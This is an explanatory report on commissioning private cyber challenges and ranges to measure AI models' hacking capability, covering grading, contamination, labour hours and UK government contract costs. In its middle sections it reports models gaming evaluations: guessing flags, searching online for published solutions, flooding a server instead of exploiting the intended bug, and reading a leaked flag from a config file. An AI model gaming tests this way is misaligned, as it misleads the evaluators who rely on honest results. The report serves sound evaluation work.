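# Commissioned cyber challenges for testing AI: expert labor, cost and difficulty calibration

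## What is a bespoke cyber challenge, and why would an evaluator pay for one?

A bespoke cyber challenge is a computer-security puzzle that a specialist writes to order for one organisation, which keeps it private and uses it to measure how well AI models can attack computer systems. The organisations that run such tests, called evaluators, include government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and companies such as Irregular, which tests models for several of the large AI laboratories. Most of these puzzles are capture-the-flag challenges (CTFs), a format from hacking competitions in which a player breaks into a prepared target and retrieves a secret string, the flag. Thousands of CTFs from past competitions are on the internet, and many are free to use, but some evaluators still pay for new ones.

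### A target, a flag and a string match

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues) adapted 40 challenges from four competitions for use with AI models. One of the simpler ones, Multiple One-Time Password, comes from the government-run competition HKCert. The target is a website that requires a username, a password and a one-time code. The player receives the site's source code and the network address of a live copy. One of the files mistakenly contains a working username and password, and a flaw in the check on the one-time code lets a player pass it with the wrong type of value. A player who spots both mistakes can log in to the live site and collect the flag.

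When an AI model takes the player's place, software around the model passes its commands to a computer and returns the output, and the model continues until it finds the flag or exhausts its budget. Each attempt is called a run. The grader, the program that decides whether a run succeeded, only has to compare two strings. Irregular counts a run as a success if the flag appears anywhere in the model's commands, their output or the model's own text, and it usually makes the flag a random string so that nobody can guess it. In late 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own tests for cheating and found that all 14 models in its Cybench logs had tried at least once to guess a flag from the wording of the puzzle, always without success.

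A string match gives no credit for partial progress. In the example above, a model that finds the password but misses the flaw scores zero, the same as a model that finds nothing. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote intermediate questions for each challenge, such as which file holds the credentials, and scored the answers separately.

Evaluators rarely draw conclusions from one challenge. They combine many into a suite and use the results together to produce one estimate of capability. AISI's suite has 96 challenges at four levels of difficulty, according to its article *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The lowest level suits someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the highest typically requires at least ten years' experience. AISI used 70 of the challenges for the comparison in that article, only eight of them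 at the highest level, and ran each model five times on every challenge.

Even a hard challenge tests particular skills in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which a model can attempt a multi-step attack, using what it finds on one machine to reach the next. The Last Ones, AISI's simulation of a corporate network, has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to finish it. Some ranges contain a series of flags (one in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* has nine), so an evaluator can report how far a model got. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps.

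### What comes with a public challenge

A public challenge comes with a ready target, though sometimes a broken one. *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) found faults such as missing files in 26 of the 210 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, another public collection. The record of people attempting a challenge is more valuable than the target itself. The competitions behind Cybench drew from about 500 to 4,493 teams each, and Zhang and colleagues took from them every challenge's first-solve time, which is the time until the first team solved it. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. First-solve time is a rough measure of difficulty because it reflects the fastest of many teams, not a typical one, but it was a good guide to which challenges were hard for the models of 2024. Without hints, none of the eight models that Zhang and colleagues tested solved a challenge with a first-solve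 time above 11 minutes.

Such data provide a free human baseline, a record of who attempted the challenge, who succeeded and how long they took. These baselines are becoming less reliable because solve times from competitions where teams use AI no longer show how fast people are on their own. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (Macaulay, Bouabid and colleagues, 2026) describes teams at the 2026 DiceCTF competition that were first to solve several challenges and openly credited their AI agent. It also describes a winning team at another event, Insomni'hack, that used AI to solve 27 of 30 challenges.

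Public challenges also come with public solutions. Competitors like to publish write-ups afterwards, and the web page introducing Cybench gives the full flag for the one-time-password puzzle. According to CAISI, this can spoil a test in two ways. A model may look up the solution during the run, or its developer may have included it in the training data.

Models often look up solutions when the evaluator leaves the internet connected. Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 Cybench challenges with web search available and no instruction against cheating. Of 210 passes, 78 (37.1%) involved cheating, mostly searches for published solutions. GPT-5.4 passed ten challenges, only two of them without cheating. The count is generous because it includes passes in which the model searched for the challenge by name, even if the search did not supply the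 answer. CAISI looked for cases in which models had obtained solutions online and found four in its older Cybench logs. An evaluator can prevent most of these lookups by cutting the connection, without commissioning a new challenge.

The argument for paying therefore depends on the training data, where the evidence is mixed. Write-ups make good training material. *Cyber-Zero* (2025) collected 6,188 of them and turned them into example runs for training a model. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) traces them to 543 competitions and 4,610 different challenges, and reports that a model trained on this corpus gained 13.1 percentage points across three public benchmarks. But *Cyber-Zero* left out write-ups from the competitions its benchmarks drew on, so the gain reflects practice on this kind of challenge and cannot come from remembering the benchmarks' answers.

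Comparisons of old and new challenges have given mixed results. Lee and colleagues entered AI agents in five live competitions, whose solutions did not yet exist, and the agents solved 6.3% of the challenges, compared with 14.4% of the older ones in NYU CTF Bench. The agents used GPT-4.1 and other models of its generation, and the live challenges may have been harder. On *AICrypto* (2025), a benchmark of cryptography problems, models did no better on the 85 challenges with official solutions online than on the 65 without, and tended to do worse. Those two groups may also have differed in difficulty, since nobody matched them for it.

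*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,435 runs by six recent models on 240 public challenges. In 127 cases the flag appeared only in the model's reasoning and not in the target's output, and human reviewers judged that the model had recalled nine of these from training. Models therefore seem to recite flags from memory only rarely, but it is harder to detect when they remember the method. A model that recalls how a puzzle works and then carries out the attack leaves a log much like that of a model that worked out the attack itself, and an outside evaluator, who cannot inspect the training data, has no good way to tell the difference. A challenge that has always been kept private largely avoids this problem.

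### Secrecy and human data

Keeping a challenge private prevents teams from publishing its solution, but it also leaves the evaluator without the solve times of hundreds of teams, which would show how hard the challenge is. Live competitions of the kind Lee and colleagues used avoid this trade-off until write-ups appear a few days later, because the puzzles are previously unreleased and human teams attempt them at the same time as the AI. However, the evaluator has to use whatever puzzles the organisers chose.

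That last drawback mattered a lot to AISI. In a February 2025 talk on the institute's work, Mahmoud Ghanem explained that AISI often gets only a short period of access to a model before release, so it chose early on to use tests that a computer can grade (Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*). AISI commissioned its first custom challenges before it adapted any public ones because it believed it knew better than any competition organiser which risks it wanted to model. Ghanem also mentioned leaked solutions as a defect of public challenges, but that was not the reason for this early decision.

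Competition puzzles have to be fun, but much of a real attack is dull. Ghanem pointed out that patiently exploring an unfamiliar network would bore the players, yet it is probably one of the obstacles on which an evaluator most wants to compare people with models. Public challenges also run almost entirely on Linux servers. Their networks are small and flat, so every machine can reach every other, and hardly any include the monitoring a defender would use to catch an intruder. A determined author could fix each of these faults within the CTF format, but by the time of the talk AISI had mostly chosen to commission ranges instead.

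AISI adapted public challenges anyway, largely because they came with a free human baseline. For its own challenges, it had to produce a baseline by getting people to attempt them and seeing how far they got. Ghanem said the team was then putting effort into this. The work is slow, and AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports measured expert times for over a third of the suite. For the rest, AISI relies on experts' estimates of how long each challenge would take.

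AISI needs these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is the task length, in human expert time, at which the model is predicted to succeed at a stated rate. In AISI's example, Claude Sonnet 4.5, another Anthropic model, has an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes. AISI estimates that the model would succeed 80% of the time on challenges that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided that they resemble those in AISI's suite and that each run stays within 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model reads and writes). Time horizons are especially useful for private suites, because outsiders who are told that a model solved 60% of the challenges cannot inspect them to judge how difficult they are.

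The translation fails when models solve nearly everything in the suite, which is called saturation. On every run, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest challenges, which take experts an estimated eight hours or more, so the suite could not set a firm upper limit on the model's time horizon.

### What the evaluator has to buy

An evaluator who commissions a private challenge needs the challenge itself, assurance that it works, and a measure of its difficulty. The challenge consists of the target, the flag, the grader, and any instructions and files the model receives.

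The need for assurance that a challenge works is easy to overlook, because competitions supply much of it automatically. When hundreds of teams attack a puzzle over a weekend, some of them will run into whatever is broken. A private challenge doesn't get that test. Its author can supply a reference solver, a script or written solution that proves the challenge can be solved, but somebody must also look for unintended solutions, which reach the flag without the skill under test. Keeping a challenge private doesn't prevent these. CAISI uses a non-public version of CVE-Bench, a benchmark built on known software vulnerabilities, with some private challenges added. Several models satisfied its grader without exploiting the intended vulnerability. In one run, GPT-4o was supposed to trigger a specific bug that would hang the server, but it overwhelmed the server with random data instead. On Cybench,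 CAISI discovered that agents had read a flag from a configuration file where someone had left it by accident.

Evaluators can measure difficulty by timing people or by asking an expert for an estimate, but timing people requires more work from the same scarce professionals who write the challenges. Their time is a larger expense than computing. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* puts the average cost of a run at around $10, even with a generous limit of 50 million tokens. At that rate, five runs at each of 96 challenges would cost about $4,800 per model. A contract price for "a challenge" may or may not include the checking and the timing.

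## What work goes into one challenge, and how many expert hours does it take?

In late 2024 AISI asked suppliers to bid for a contract to build cyber ranges modelled on company networks. The public record of the contract, Contracts Finder's *Cyber Range Scenarios for Enterprise Networks* (2025), lists what the winner had to deliver:

- a specification of the range, which had to work with Inspect, AISI's software for running tests on models
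- specifications of the tasks that a model would attempt inside the range
- a reference solver for every task, with all solutions going to AISI
- an automated grader that gives details of how well the model did
- human baselines, and estimates of the expertise that each task requires

The supplier did not have to build the software that connects a model to the range, but it was not allowed to test the tasks on any model that keeps logs, presumably because AISI cannot control copies of the challenge in a developer's logs. This rule can add to the labour, because challenge writers must either work without the help of an ordinary chatbot or run an open-weight model (one whose files anyone can download) on a private machine.

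A single custom challenge needs much the same things on a smaller scale. The list doesn't separately include a review by someone other than the author, although the people who attempt the tasks for the human baseline would run into many of the faults a reviewer would find.

### From a skill to a working target

An author starts by choosing the skill to test. For a mid-level web challenge, it might be noticing that a site checks who its users are but not what each user may do. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), which turned 40 known flaws into tests for AI agents, includes a real example. In Lunary, a platform for AI developers, a user could delete another organisation's project because the code never checked that the project belonged to the user's own organisation.

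The choice of skill also depends on the rest of the suite. METR, a research organisation that measures how well AI models handle long tasks on their own, used to pay outsiders to write such tasks, including some in cybersecurity. Its *Bounty* announcement, last updated in early 2024, asked for tasks that would stop a model for different reasons. If every task had the same obstacle, a small improvement in a model could raise its score across the whole suite. An outside author cannot judge alone whether a private challenge repeats an obstacle, because only the buyer knows what the suite already contains.

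METR had authors write a specification before they built anything. It covered the prompt, the files and machines available, the steps to a solution, the hardest of those steps, the scoring, and an estimate of how long a person would need. METR advised authors to send in every specification for comment, because design faults are much easier to correct before implementation begins.

The flaw may be a single missing line of code, but most of the design work goes into its surroundings. A site with one page and one button gives the flaw away, so the author has to invent a plausible application with ordinary features, accounts and data. The author also has to leave enough evidence for a solver to reason towards the flaw. OtterSec, a security firm that helps run competitions, warns in *Challenge design*, its guide for organisers, that a challenge is unclear rather than difficult if a solver can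 only progress by guessing what the author had in mind.

The next step is to build the target. Zhang and colleagues started from real software, but they still had to install its libraries, start its servers and fill its databases. For Lunary, they wrote scripts that launch the web application and its database, create the tables and load them with data. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2025) built the targets in *CVE-Bench* around 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications. They typically put the website in one container (an isolated package holding a program and everything it needs) and the database in another. Where an attack needs a victim, such as a user who opens a malicious page, they also had to simulate the victim. They gave the administrator accounts random passwords to discourage models from guessing them.

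### The solver, the grader and the packaging

Writing the reference solver often exposes faults in the design. Legitimate Business Syndicate (LegitBS) ran the competition at the DEF CON hacking conference from 2013 to 2017. According to LegitBS's *Qualifiers* (2017), challenge writers had to supply a solver that worked reliably on the live system for every challenge. For many flaws in earlier finals, they had only needed to show that a player could take control of the program. In 2017 the group built the finals around a processor it had invented and required proof that every flaw could lead to the flag. It then found that a player who had taken control would often have almost no way to continue, so it added a page of memory containing the missing pieces of code.

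Adapting a known vulnerability still requires this work. Zhang and colleagues started from reports by the people who had found the flaws, but the instructions often left out steps. Even when the team managed to repeat an attack by hand, it had to turn it into a script that would run in the same environment as the AI agent.

How much work the grader takes depends on the goal. If the goal is to find a flag, the grader only has to match a string. Zhu and colleagues instead accepted any of eight outcomes, so their grader for a WordPress site checks, among other things, whether the front page still responds, whether a particular file has appeared and whether a database table has changed. Each extra outcome adds code to test and another possible unintended solution. For example, GPT-4o achieved the denial-of-service outcome in CAISI's tests by flooding a server.

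BountyBench uses a stricter check that takes more work to build. An attack counts only if it succeeds against the vulnerable version of the software and fails against a repaired one. Each challenge therefore needs a working repair as well as a working attack, and Zhang and colleagues had to write the repair when none was available. They also wrote tests to confirm that the rest of the application still worked, ran each test several times, and fixed or removed any that gave inconsistent results.

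Packaging prepares the challenge to run repeatedly without supervision. Every run has to begin from the same state, with no files left over from the previous run. LegitBS favoured programs that save nothing to disk between connections, which makes this much easier. A capable model can also look weak for less obvious reasons listed in METR's announcement: the grader may reject a correct answer because of its format, the instructions may leave out a file the model needs, or the task may require an interactive program that the model's software cannot operate.

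METR also required task authors to supply a step-by-step solution, a scoring guide and at least five examples of final answers at different levels of success. They had to describe a complete attempt by someone who had not written the task and had seen only its prompt, and to note which parts of the task nobody had tested. The person making the attempt recorded progress about every 30 minutes, so the hours spent testing the task also gave a rough measure of its difficulty.

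The last stage is revision, and much of it begins only when other people start using the work. In early 2017, the LegitBS member who built the custom processor thought its tools had no faults left to fix. Once the rest of the team began writing challenges with them, the tools often needed ten or more small changes and repairs in a day, and could need twenty on a weekend day. Someone writing a bespoke web challenge, a much smaller job than building a processor, has the same trouble noticing assumptions that nobody else shares. In OtterSec's *Prerequisites*, challenge authors therefore test one another's work. METR expected quality assurance to take "a substantial fraction of the total labor".

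### What the published hours cover

CVE-Bench gives the most specific figure, reporting that it typically took 5 to 24 person-hours to set up a vulnerable application and reproduce the attack on it. At that rate, all 40 vulnerabilities would have taken 200 to 960 person-hours. This covers building the target and writing the reference solver, but not the grader or the task description. The flaws didn't have to be invented because each one was already in a public database.

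The figure probably also leaves out hours spent on vulnerabilities that Zhu and colleagues could not reproduce, since they excluded those. BountyBench later cited the same 5 to 24 hours as the time needed to verify each task, which could mislead a buyer into treating it as the time for review alone.

Zhang and colleagues write that adding systems and tasks to their own benchmark took up to tens of hours each. This estimate covers more work than the CVE-Bench figure because their tasks needed repairs and tests of the application's health as well as attacks. It is too vague to give an average per task, though, and one system could serve several tasks.

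A benchmark from outside security suggests that writing a good task and its grading can take a working day, even when there is no target to build. *Mind2Web 2* (2025) consists of 130 web-research tasks, each with its own grading script. Collecting the tasks and developing the scripts took at least 1,000 hours of human labour, or nearly 8 hours per task. The grading was unusually elaborate, so a CTF challenge with a simple flag could take less time.

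METR has not said how many hours its tasks took to create. In a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, one of its researchers said that creating high-quality tasks from scratch was so expensive that the team made about as few as it could while keeping the uncertainty acceptable. METR's paper on time horizons used 170 tasks, and the discussion focused on the 32 that were fully private. The researcher would have liked 170 good private tasks, but the team did not have enough time to build them.

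Competition organisers describe much longer projects. Michael Debono of OtterSec complains that an author can spend months on a novel challenge, only for a new AI model to solve it at the first attempt (Debono (2026), in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund*). LegitBS's processor is an extreme case. Its creator wrote the first design document in August 2014, began serious programming in late 2015 and released the result to players in July 2017. The project had about 13,000 lines of code by early 2017. The creator also wrote more than 2,800 lines of a challenge for the processor, but abandoned that challenge to concentrate on the tools.

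None of these figures is backed by a published timesheet. The CVE-Bench range and the Mind2Web 2 total are the closest to measurements, because the people who did the work reported them in hours soon afterwards. BountyBench gives only an order of magnitude. The competition accounts are recollections of calendar time, and months of evenings and weekends could mean anywhere from a few dozen hours to many hundreds. Debono's remark is also part of an argument that AI is spoiling competitions, so it is weak evidence of how long a typical challenge takes.

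### A 60-hour ledger

These sources support a rough budget for one custom challenge. The hypothetical ledger below assumes a mid-level web challenge with one application, one database and a flag, which a competent professional who has never seen it could solve in about six hours.

| Work | Hours | What makes the line grow |
|---|---:|---|
| Design of the flaw and its surroundings | 8 | A less familiar flaw, or several that must work together |
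| Building the target | 20 | More services, machines and realistic data |
| Reference solver | 8 | A longer or less reliable attack |
| Grader and packaging | 8 | Goals other than a flag |
| Independent review | 8 | More time for a newcomer to solve it |
| Fixes | 8 | More parts that can break |
| **Total** | **60** | |

Building the target and the solver takes 28 hours in total, slightly above the top of the CVE-Bench range. That is reasonable for an author who has to write the application as well as break it. Adapting existing software could save many of those hours, but the software's flaws might already be in a model's training data.

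Raising the difficulty adds more hours to some lines of the ledger than to others. A hard cryptography puzzle may need only a page of code, so the target still takes little time to build, while the design and the solver take much longer. The grader hardly changes as long as the task is still to find a flag. Independent review time grows almost in proportion to solving time, because the reviewer has to attempt the challenge without help. In the ledger, the reviewer spends six hours solving the challenge and two writing up any problems. If the challenge took four times as long to solve, the review would take 26 hours instead of 8, and the total would rise to 78 even if no other line changed.

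The increase could be larger if the reviewer finds a serious fault. LegitBS wanted each challenge tested by someone with no prior knowledge of it, so the same person couldn't test a revised version. If the author of the longer challenge had to redesign the flaw after the first review, a second reviewer would need another 26 hours, bringing the total to 104 hours before counting the redesign.

The ledger leaves out challenges that never become usable. If an evaluator discards one in four after all 60 hours of work, each usable challenge takes 80 hours. The ledger also leaves out the human baseline. Timing three more professionals at six hours each would add 18 hours, and more if some failed and the evaluator had to replace them.

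As a loose comparison, METR's base price for a finished task was three times the estimated cost of paying a person to complete it. For a six-hour challenge, that would cover 18 hours of work at the solver's rate, less than a third of the 60 hours budgeted. METR mostly wanted longer tasks, with simple environments where possible, and tasks that need little setup don't need 20 hours of building. Even so, the gap is a reason to treat 60 hours as one plausible budget rather than a standard.

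AI could reduce the hours on some of these lines. In BountyBench, agents from 2025 repaired up to 90% of the flaws and, when given a description of the flaw, successfully attacked up to 67.5%. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that adding a task involves the same work, because each new task needs an attack and a repair. They expected that checking the quality of automatically made tasks would remain difficult. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the estimate for building, in particular, may now be too high. If a model can write the solver without help, the author saves several hours but also learns that the challenge is too easy to test that model's limits.

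### Why a range takes so much longer

Most CTFs can run in containers, which share the core of the host machine's operating system. This works for a set of Linux services but makes it hard to include Windows machines or specialised equipment. Ghanem explained that AISI considered adding network controls to its container system but chose instead to run whole virtual machines on powerful physical servers, which let it install almost any operating system and arrange the network as it wished. Someone then has to install and configure each machine, and set up firewalls so that an attacker who controls one part of the network cannot immediately see the rest.

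Defensive monitoring is another system to build, and its tools have to raise alarms realistically. The Last Ones is divided into four separate network sections, but AISI notes that its ranges currently have no active defenders, defensive tools or penalty for setting off an alert. Adding active defenders will take even more work, but RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends it, partly because ranges that do not respond to an attack may soon be saturated.

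The contents of the machines also have to make sense together. Ghanem gave the example of a document on one machine that reveals how another part of the network is arranged. To place such a clue, the author has to keep the whole attack in mind and make every machine the clue refers to match it. A false lead, meaning a machine that looks promising but leads nowhere, is useful only if it resembles something a real company would have and does not accidentally open a shortcut. If the goal is to cause an effect rather than find a flag, the author may also have to imitate the affected system, such as the controller of an industrial machine.

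Small faults compound when an attack has many steps. If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones worked 99% of the time, a perfect solver would finish the whole attack in only about 72% of runs. The builder therefore has to make each step far more reliable than a single challenge would need to be. Testing is also slow, because a fault near the end may appear only after someone has completed every earlier step.

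Most of the published evidence on the labour comes from defence exercises, in which teams of people protect a simulated network from attackers. *AEGIS* (Tung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts needed up to 30 person-months to prepare two attack paths for a three-day exercise in Singapore in 2025. The office part of the network had 46 machines and appliances in four compartments. At 160 working hours a month, 30 person-months is 4,800 hours, or 80 times the total in the ledger above. The figure is an upper bound, and it comes from a team presenting a tool to reduce that labour. An AI evaluator might need less work, because these paths had to be believable and instructive for human defenders over three days. However, the figure does not clearly include building the network.

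Older accounts are consistent with a large effort but give no total in hours. *Lessons Learned From Complex Hands-on Defence Exercises in a Cyber Range* (Vykopal, Vizvary and colleagues, 2017) describes a one-day exercise that a Czech team ran on a network of about 110 machines. Such exercises typically take several months to prepare and involve administrators, penetration testers (people hired to attack a client's systems), incident handlers, managers and lawyers. The design work was smaller than the machine count suggests because each defending team had its own network to protect. *Optimization of Cyber Defense Exercises Using Balanced Software Development Methodology* (Ošlejšek and Pitner, 2021), a later analysis of the same kind of exercise, attributes much of the cost to the fact that every new exercise is unique and organisers tend to develop it ad hoc.

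Vykopal and colleagues found that repeating an exercise took far less effort than the first run, and that after one or two repetitions they could skip the full rehearsal. AI evaluators benefit even more, since they can run the same range many times without assembling teams of defenders and referees. Saving this effort depends on being able to restore the range quickly. Platt, von Bereghy and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Cyber Exercises with High-Fidelity Realism*, say that hand-built labs are difficult to reset and take a team weeks to set up.

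AISI's contract allowed much less time than the exercises took. It ran for about seven weeks, from 13 March to 30 April 2025. One person working full time supplies roughly 280 hours in that period, so a supplier that needed 4,800 hours would have to assign about 17 people. The record does not show how many people worked on the contract, how much they prepared beforehand or how much existing material they reused. Reuse could plausibly explain the short schedule. SpecterOps (2026), a security company that sells ranges for testing AI, advertises scenarios built from attack paths that its experts have already used against real clients. A supplier with such a collection does not have to invent the central attack, but it still has to build a network around it.

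Several groups are trying to automate the construction. Platt and colleagues generate a complete company network from one file describing the organisation. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) covers ARCeR, whose AI agents build and deploy a cyber range from a plain-language description. The survey concludes that experts still have to design the scenario and review the result. Ghanem was doubtful about an older approach, in which a program combines ready-made weaknesses in different ways. This approach can produce many routes through a network, but it is poor at creating a story whose clues on different machines fit together.

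Tung and colleagues' tool, AEGIS, goes further by trying real attacks on an existing network and searching for sequences that work, though people still supplied the network and the goal of the attack. They report that it cut the time needed to prepare attack paths from months to days, and that participants in the Singapore exercise rated its paths about as highly as human-made ones for learning, engagement, believability and challenge. These ratings concern the paths' use in training defenders and do not establish that each path tests the intended skills and has no easier alternative, which an evaluator would also need to know.

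More money may not quickly solve the shortage of people who can do the remaining manual work. A range builder has to understand how companies arrange their networks, how attackers move through them and how defenders watch for intruders. Ghanem said good ranges are lacking because people with these skills are busy defending real systems, and he also blamed a lack of suitable products. He added that security teams often lack good test copies even of their own networks, because the engineers who would maintain them have more urgent work. This is one practitioner's theory, not a survey of the labour market. Most existing ranges were built to train people, often by demonstrating one particular weakness, or to test earlier kinds of AI. Adapting one for current models requires many of the same specialists.

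## What have buyers paid for private challenges and ranges?

The UK government has published more than any other buyer about what this work costs. AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which issues a public notice when it awards a contract. Between September 2023 and January 2025, DSIT awarded outside specialists five contracts, worth nearly £3 million in total, wholly or partly to build cyber tests for AI models. A sixth, awarded in July 2025, is larger but covers much more than cyber tests.

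### Six government contracts

| Supplier | Contract dates | Value | What DSIT bought |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Trail of Bits | From 18 September 2023 | £406,100 | Evaluations of cyber capabilities |
| Gray Swan | 28 June to 27 October 2024 | £440,000 | Private CTFs, simulated end-to-end attacks and tests of AI safeguards |
| Rethink Priorities | 3 December 2024 to 30 September 2025 | £545,000 | Private CTFs |
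| Hack The Box | 2 January to 30 June 2025 | £590,500 | Ranges modelled on critical infrastructure |
| SpecterOps | 13 March to 30 April 2025 | £999,600 | Ranges modelled on company networks |
| Rethink Priorities UK | From 1 July 2025 | £5,000,000 | Research and evaluations on cyber and autonomy |

The earliest contract dates from when AISI's predecessor was called the AI Foundation Model Taskforce. According to DSIT's *Impact Assessment of Global Proliferation of AI Cyber Capabilities on National Security* (2023), the contract went to the security consultancy Trail of Bits without a competition, because DSIT believed no other company could do the work. The document's full title refers to months two and three of a project, so the contract may have covered only about two months. Because no other company bid, the price is weak evidence of what the work would cost on an open market.

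Gray Swan, an AI security company, was hired for two jobs at a total price of £440,000. For the first, DSIT (2024) wanted private CTFs that test specific skills, along with longer exercises that simulate a whole attack. For the second, it wanted tests of how easily an attacker could get past an AI agent's safeguards. The notice does not give a separate price for each job.

The Rethink Priorities contract is the best guide to the price of CTFs, since DSIT (2025) describes it as paying only for their design and building. Rethink Priorities is a think tank, not a security firm, and DSIT's *DPS Schedule 6 (Order Form Template and Order Schedules)*, the order form for the contract, lists a company called Crystal Peak as the key subcontractor. DSIT had hired Crystal Peak Security directly in March 2024 for £183,675, according to its *Cyber Operations and Reverse Engineering Automation*. The £545,000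 therefore probably covers Rethink Priorities' management as well as Crystal Peak's technical work, and the people who wrote the challenges would have received less than DSIT paid.

The two range contracts had almost identical requirements. DSIT (2025) asks for the same solvers, graders and human baselines in its notice for Hack The Box, a company best known for online hacking practice, as it did for the company networks. But SpecterOps, which DSIT lists as "SpecOpsInc", received about 70% more for a seven-week contract than Hack The Box did for a six-month one. One supplier may have built more ranges than the other, or larger ones.

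DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) describes the £5 million contract only as research and evaluations and does not mention CTFs or ranges, so the total should not be read as a price for cyber challenges. The notice also gives an initial estimate of £2.5 million, half the final total, and does not explain the difference. DSIT received 18 bids, which shows that suppliers were no longer scarce, at least for work this broad. Quality counted for 70% of the decision and price for 20%.

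### Related contracts, and buyers outside the UK

AISI spent some of its money on deciding what to test. In September 2024, DSIT hired Pattern Labs (now Irregular) for £459,000 (DSIT, 2024). Pattern Labs was to plan a comprehensive set of evaluations, explain why it was comprehensive, and design questions for the most important capabilities. It was also to advise DSIT on how to use these evaluations and give feedback on DSIT's other evaluations and products. An evaluator that already knows which skills it wants to test can avoid most of this cost.

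AISI also set up a fund, not limited to cyber, to buy evaluations from outside and "massively increase" the number it had. DSIT paid Smarter Society £2.3 million to administer the fund from October 2024 to March 2025 (DSIT, 2025). That is a lot for five months of administration, so the sum probably includes payments to the people who wrote the evaluations.

Work with human participants can cost more than building the challenges. DSIT (2025) awarded RAND Europe £692,955 for a series of studies on how much AI helps people of varying ability carry out cyberattacks. That is £148,000 more than the contract for private CTFs, though these studies are larger than a human baseline because they have to compare people who have AI with people who don't.

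DSIT does not appear to have published an award for private cyber challenges in 2026. In January, DSIT (2026) published a notice for AISI work worth £348,959, but that work is to monitor the risks of using AI in critical infrastructure. The lack of an award may be because AISI can now order challenges through its £5 million partner without a new notice each time.

The EU AI Act Newsletter reported in 2025 that the European Union's AI Office would also offer €9.08 million of work in six lots, one of them on cyber offence. An even split would give each lot about €1.5 million, but the scope of the work varies by lot. Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, the winner of the cyber lot has to develop new evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission, run workshops, bring existing public tests into the Commission's framework and give regular briefings on new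 risks. The lot's budget therefore pays for a small advisory service, of which private challenges are one part.

### Rates by the hour and by the task

The AI Security Institute (AISI) also published prices for single tasks in late 2024, when it offered a bounty for tests of how well models act on their own, such as whether a model could copy itself across the internet. It expected to pay £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful task, and more for exceptional ones. If the lowest payment was for work at the lowest hourly rate and the highest payment for work at the highest rate, these figures imply 30 to 75 hours of work per task. The 60 hours budgeted earlier for a mid-level web challenge fall inside that range. Since the bounty was for autonomy tasks, this is only a rough check on the price of a cyber challenge.

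The bounty also left most of the risk with the author. AISI reviewed a design, then gave successful applicants £2,000 towards computing costs, and paid the bounty only if the finished test met its criteria. If AISI rejected one task in four, an author who wanted to average £150 for every hour worked would have to earn £200 an hour on the accepted tasks.

Hiring security professionals to supply timing data seems to cost less per hour than hiring them to write challenges. In *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, a recruitment notice with a deadline in March 2026, Lyptus Research offered them up to $100 an hour for timing data on offensive cyber tasks. It asked for at least 6 to 12 hours, and for 30 or more from people whose skills were a strong match. Professionals could also volunteer without pay, so the average cost may have been well below $100 an hour, but a company that needs results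 by a certain date could not count on volunteers.

AI developers buy similar tasks in much larger quantities to train models by trial and error. Each task is set in a simulated workplace or website, called an environment, and a program must be able to grade it. Barber and Denain questioned 18 people in this industry for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. Several put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, and one founder said $20,000 was possible but rare.

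The price per task is low partly because many tasks can share one environment, which has its own price. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts the cost of website copies at about $20,000 each, and one of Barber and Denain's interviewees put a high-quality copy of the workplace chat program Slack at around $300,000. If 100 tasks share a $20,000 website copy, it adds $200 to the cost of each. A CTF author usually builds a new target for every challenge, so the cost of the target isn't spread across several challenges.

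Privacy also raises the price. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that exclusive deals cost roughly four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones, because the seller can't sell the same work to another laboratory. At that multiple, the usual range would become $800 to $10,000 for an exclusive task. However, Kourabi and Patel report that most of these companies already sell exclusively, so the usual range may include the premium. AISI has sometimes owned the work but allowed limited reuse. Under one DSIT order form, AISI owns everything the AI company Faculty develops, but Faculty may reuse the work if it notifies AISI in advance, unless AISI refuses with reasonable justification. DSIT has blacked out the subject of that work.

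Advertised pay for building training environments is close to the lower half of AISI's bounty rates. OpenTrain's *RL Environment Developer* listing offers $50 to $150 an hour for software-engineering environments, and Terac's *RL Environment Engineers* listing offers $120 for environments based on office work. These rates are paid to individuals, and a company employing them also has to cover management, checking and profit. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts was not very hard, but managing them and controlling quality was hard. Experts may be harder to find in security, given Ghanem's account of how few people can build good ranges.

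### A budget for 20 challenges

These rates are enough for an illustrative budget. If each challenge takes 60 hours to build and check at £150 an hour, the middle of AISI's bounty range, that work costs £9,000. Having three experts attempt the challenge for six hours each at £100 an hour adds £1,800. The £100 rate is slightly high, since Lyptus Research offered at most $100. The total is £10,800 per challenge, or £216,000 for 20.

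The total depends heavily on how long the challenges take to solve. In the 60-hour ledger, 54 hours stay the same whatever the difficulty, and the remaining six are the time that an independent reviewer spends solving the challenge. If *t* is the solving time in hours and *n* is the number of experts timed, the cost of one challenge in pounds is:

8,100 + (150 + 100*n*) × *t*

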